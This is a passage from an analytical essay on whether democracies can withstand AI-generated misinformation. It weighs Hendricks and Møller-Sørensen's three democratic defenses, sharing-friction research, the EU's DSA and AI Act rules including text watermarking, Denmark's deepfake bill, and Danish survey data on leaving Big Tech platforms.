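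More than half of Americans told Pew in September 2025 that they were not confident they could detect AI-generated content, according to Capital News Service's *Experts warn of future campaigns made fake thanks to AI* (2026). Their caution is reasonable, and asking a chatbot will not always help. Most of the chatbots the Brennan Center tested failed to recognize AI-generated material, even when they had produced it themselves. But people who doubt they can spot fakes have not necessarily rejected genuine content.

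Simon and Altay cite a more relevant analysis, which combined studies from 40 countries with more than 194,000 participants. The participants were good at telling true news from false, and when they erred, they tended to doubt true stories more than they believed false ones. The analysis covered news in general, so it can't establish that AI made people too skeptical, but it does suggest that AI fakes are reaching people who already are.

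When fakes are a small minority of political clips, a voter who doubts clips at random will be wrong more often than one who believes them all. Suppose a voter sees 100 clips, five of them fake. If she believes them all, she is wrong five times. If fear of deepfakes leads her to reject half of them at random, she is wrong about 50 times, because on average she dismisses 47 or 48 genuine clips and accepts two or three fakes.

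But doubt need not be random. In 2025 Deirdre Henderson, the lieutenant governor of Utah, warned voters about an AI-generated image of election results that someone had posted before the polls closed. A voter who reacts by checking the official count is better informed, while one who starts to doubt the official count too has been harmed by the image even if he never believed it. Simon and Altay suggest that a flood of AI content may increase the value of authentic material, which would push people toward the more useful kind of doubt.

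To find out which reaction is more common, researchers can show one group a deepfake, or a warning about deepfakes, and then ask that group and a control group to judge the same genuine clip. If the first group is more likely to call the clip fake, the exposure has reduced its trust in real evidence. Surveys about people's worries can't isolate that effect, because respondents may have lost faith in the news for reasons unrelated to AI.

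Hendricks's claim about trust is plausible, and the surveys confirm that many people feel the uncertainty he describes. But they don't show that deepfakes caused it, or that voters have begun to reject genuine material because of them.

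## What does Hendricks think protects democracies, and is it enough?

Hendricks and Møller-Sørensen end their March 2026 essay more hopefully than its title suggests. They write in the RÆSON book that democracies have the foundations to resist people who want to "move fast and break things", as long as citizens notice the damage and mobilize. They name three defenses. The first is a constitution that divides power, with independent courts, free media and a parliament that oversees the government. The second is a culture that values political equality, civil rights and pluralism, which citizens absorb through education, civil society and public debate. The third is a capacity for self-criticism and reform, because dissatisfied citizens can argue, vote and change their institutions without bringing the system down.

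Hendricks and Møller-Sørensen are referring here to the threat from the "Dark Enlightenment", an anti-democratic movement that developed online in the 2000s around the blogger Curtis Yarvin and the philosopher Nick Land. Its followers reject political equality and want a competent elite to run the state as a chief executive runs a company. They call universities, cultural institutions and the media "the Cathedral" and accuse them of putting progressive values beyond criticism. Hendricks and Møller-Sørensen consider the movement marginal, but say Thiel and US Vice President J.D. Vance regularly refer to Yarvin's ideas.

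The two writers don't apply these defenses to AI-generated misinformation. They say only that AI may weaken freedom, equality and accountability unless there are clear frameworks for regulation, transparency and democratic control. They don't say what the frameworks should contain.

### Would the same defenses stop false stories?

Judges can use the constitution to stop someone from replacing parliament with a chief executive, but spreading a false story doesn't require changing any law. In the invented town described earlier, a sender uses AI to convince 4,000 voters that the mayor secretly plans to close the hospital. A court could block an unlawful closure, but it can't make those voters stop believing in the plan. If they vote the mayor out because of it, the election will have followed every rule, even though the plan never existed.

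Self-correction is the most vulnerable of the three defenses. Hendricks and Møller-Sørensen say it works through public debate, elections and reform, and that AI strains that debate. Democratic culture is more resilient, since a month of fakes won't undo what people learned over years at school. But citizens also learn democratic values through public debate, so a long decline in its quality would eventually harm the culture too.

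Courts depend least on a well-informed public, and an earlier chapter of the book gives an example from Brazil. In 2024 the Supreme Court judge Alexandre de Moraes ordered X to remove accounts that were spreading misinformation. X refused, and when Moraes moved to block the platform, Musk's satellite internet company Starlink announced that it would keep X available. The standoff lasted weeks, and X lost market share before Musk gave in and closed the accounts. Moraes could act without first winning a public argument, but he had to name particular accounts in his order, which gets harder if a sender can use AI to keep opening new ones.

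Free media are a weaker defense than their place on the list implies. Newspapers have to compete for attention, and the same essay describes how Bezos, who owns *The Washington Post*, stopped it from endorsing Kamala Harris in 2024. The essay also counts the United States among the countries whose institutions can keep anti-democratic ideas in check. Yet in another chapter Hendricks and Møller-Sørensen write that Trump governs mostly by decree, bypassing Congress. If they are right, a constitution protects a country only as far as the people in its institutions are willing to use it.

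### Why platforms don't protect users by themselves

In the February 2026 chapter, Hendricks gives an economic reason why democracies can't leave this job to the platforms. He sees the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs how platforms deal with illegal content, as an attempt to secure online the autonomy that liberal democracies already pay to protect offline. The DSA makes users more expensive for platforms, which have to pay for the safeguards and also lose income if the safeguards slow traffic and reduce engagement.

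Hendricks adds that a technology company allied with the government has something like a state guarantee that its users will continue to cost it little. He points to January 2025, when Zuckerberg announced that user-written "community notes" would replace outside fact-checkers on Meta's American platforms, and promised to work with Trump to "push back on governments around the world". Hendricks overstates the change by calling it the end of all moderation, since Meta relaxed some of its rules but kept others.

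The argument is strongest for protections that reduce engagement. Some protections pay for themselves, because a platform full of scams and abuse will lose users and advertisers. But a platform earns money from a false story that keeps people reading and arguing, so removing the story costs it money.

### Slowing down the share button

Friction is the most concrete remedy Hendricks has worked on. In the February chapter he says it is "scientifically demonstrated" that friction works against the spread of misinformation. His footnote links to a 2025 article he co-wrote in the journal *npj Complexity*. Laura Jahn, a doctoral student at his center, led the study, which involved researchers from Copenhagen and Indiana, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Small digital frictions can slow the spread of misinformation* (2025).

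The researchers built a computer model of how posts spread on platforms such as X, Bluesky and Mastodon. When they added a small obstacle to sharing, such as a pop-up message, simulated users shared less, but the quality of what they shared did not necessarily improve. The researchers then added a learning element, which on a real platform could be a short quiz on how to define misinformation and what the platform does to limit it. With both the obstacle and the learning element, the average quality of shared posts rose significantly.

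Suppose, for illustration, that users share 1,000 posts a day and 200 of them are false. If a pop-up halves all sharing, they share 500 posts, of which 100 are false, so 20 percent of shared posts are still false. Hendricks's account of attention suggests that this percentage matters a great deal. Platforms already have far more posts than anyone can read, so a user who spends an hour on the feed will read just as many posts, and a fifth of them will still be false. If a quiz also leads people to hold back another 40 false posts, the figure falls to 13 percent. On this reasoning, most of the benefit comes from the learning element, unless friction also makes people spend less time on the platform.

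"Scientifically demonstrated" is therefore too strong. Simulated users learn from a quiz because the researchers programmed them to, but real users may click through it as they do with cookie notices. Jahn and Hendricks plan to test the idea in realistic settings, ideally with a large platform, or else on simulated platforms built for research. The large platforms have good reason to decline if Hendricks is right about what friction costs.

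AI raises further problems. A language model can answer the quiz instantly, so friction would slow human users more than automated accounts. It wouldn't affect paid advertising, where American campaigns spent heavily on AI in 2026, or private conversations with chatbots. And someone who pauses over a convincing deepfake may still believe it. Friction does have a real advantage, though, because nobody has to decide which posts are true or made by a machine, so it can't turn into censorship of one side. Garland, Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2026) also see promise in the general approach. In *The case against efficiency*, they argue that platforms often sacrifice deliberation and trust for speed, and that slower design deserves serious study.

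### What Europe has done

If platforms won't accept the cost voluntarily, governments can make them. Hendricks and Møller-Sørensen see some grounds for optimism in the EU, which has passed the DSA, the Digital Markets Act on competition, and the AI Act. In March 2026, they thought Brussels was resisting the technology companies' objections for the time being. But they also thought the laws had not stopped a few American firms from taking over Europe's information infrastructure, and that there was "a very long way" to go.

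They believe that EU fines have been too large for companies to write off as a cost of doing business. The book's main example leaves room for doubt. In December 2025 the EU fined X €120 million over advertising transparency, deceptive design and its refusal to give researchers access to data. If ignoring a rule saved a platform €200 million a year and regulators caught it every second year, a €120 million fine would cost it an average of €60 million a year, and breaking the rule would still be profitable. The fine clearly angered Musk, who called for the abolition of the EU and threatened to go after the officials responsible, but that doesn't establish that it changed how X operates.

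Since March the EU has tightened one part of its AI rules and delayed another. Mladina's *Prepoved globokih ponaredkov s spolno vsebino* (2026) reports that in June the European Parliament approved a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images, video or audio of recognizable people without their consent. The ban began to apply on December 2, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It protects people from a serious harm and may spare some politicians from being smeared with sexual deepfakes, but it doesn't cover most political deepfakes.

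The same amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Annex III of the Act lists credit scoring and decisions about public benefits as high-risk. These uses are close to what worries Hendricks when he writes that all data is credit information, so Europe is moving more slowly here than he would presumably like.

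### Labels for machine-made content

The AI Act also requires companies to mark AI-generated content so that others can identify it. For text, this means a watermark. A language model chooses each word partly by chance, and its developer can make certain words slightly more likely. Anyone with the key can check whether those words appear too often. Suppose a model normally picks "large" over "big" half the time, and the developer raises that to 55 percent. Over 1,000 such choices, the favored words appear about 550 times instead of 500, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in a thousand texts. Over 20 choices, they appear about 11 times instead of 10, which could easily happen by chance. A watermark can therefore identify a long report much more reliably than a short political post.

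In August 2026, Mike Masnick objected on the technology blog Techdirt that the EU had aimed the rule at a deepfake threat that never really materialized. He expects people who dislike AI to use the marks to accuse anyone who has used it, even for editing. The EU's code of practice exempts text that a model has only tidied up or translated, but Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, chose to watermark that text too, and worldwide.

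Masnick dismisses the threat too quickly, given the deceptive ads in that autumn's American campaigns, but he is more convincing about what a watermark can reveal. It can indicate that a machine wrote a text, but not whether the text is true. An accurate AI summary of a new law would carry a watermark, while fake news that Boris of Veles copied out by hand would not. A propagandist who runs a model at home can also leave the watermark out.

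### Denmark's deepfake bill

On October 8, 2026, Danish Culture Minister Zenia Stampe introduced a bill that would ban sharing realistic digital imitations of a person's appearance or voice without their consent. She told the news agency Ritzau that someone had turned a photograph from her profile into a video in which she seemed to speak, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). She also mentioned Karsten Hønge, a left-wing politician whose likeness had been misused in hundreds of false posts about Greenland. Political deepfakes were rare in Denmark in 2024, but the Hønge case suggests that they are becoming more common.

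The bill would work through the DSA. Once Danish law makes an imitation illegal, the person it depicts can report it as illegal content and use the EU's removal procedures, as the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), explained when describing an earlier draft. That draft protected people for 50 years after their death. The government has been slow. The political agreement behind the bill dates from June 2025, and the draft set a starting date of July 1, 2026, according to the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026). Stampe now hopes the law will take effect at the new year.

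The bill permits satire, parody and political criticism unless they amount to misinformation that seriously endangers others, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). Stampe concedes that the line will be hard to draw and wants the courts to draw it. The Danish People's Party's 2024 video of Mette Frederiksen abolishing Christmas would probably count as parody, so the law might well have left Denmark's best-known political deepfake online. The bill also wouldn't cover invented people, so someone who can't legally imitate the mayor could still generate a nurse who never existed and have her announce that the hospital is closing.

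### What citizens are willing to do

Hendricks and Møller-Sørensen also see hope in European efforts to set age limits on social media and build a more independent information infrastructure. Denmark's digital ministry, for instance, decided in 2025 to phase out Microsoft software in its daily work. A ministry can order its staff to change software, but a European social network would need people to choose to join. It would also have the same incentives as Facebook if it made its money by selling users' attention.

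Filstrup, van Dalen and de Vreese (2026), in *Demokratiet i skyggen af Big Tech*, give some idea of how many Danes would make the move. In June 2025 they surveyed 1,201 members of an online panel, aged 18 to 92 and representative of Danish adults by sex, age and region. Of these, 81 percent were worried about the technology giants' role in spreading misinformation and 80 percent about their power to influence public opinion, but far fewer were prepared to leave.

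| Step | Think it affects the companies | Likely to do it themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Give up social media (for the second figure, delete their profile) | 64% | 30% |
| Use alternative platforms (for the second figure, create a profile) | 61% | 26% |

The contrast between worry and action is a little smaller than it looks. Filstrup and colleagues counted people who were "a little worried" as worried, but grouped people who were "a little likely" to act with those who were unlikely to. They also asked about technology companies in general, and about intentions, which people often fail to carry out. Still, the reluctance makes sense. A parent who leaves Facebook on her own misses the messages from her child's football team, and her leaving hardly affects Facebook. If the whole team moved to another platform together, nobody would miss the messages.

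Respondents seem to understand this. Seventy percent said that consumers have a responsibility to counter the companies' harmful effects, but 84 percent said the same of the Danish government and 86 percent of the EU. Hendricks's call for citizens to mobilize may therefore do more to change how people vote than to make them delete their accounts, although voters will still have to decide which politicians to trust after a campaign on those same platforms.
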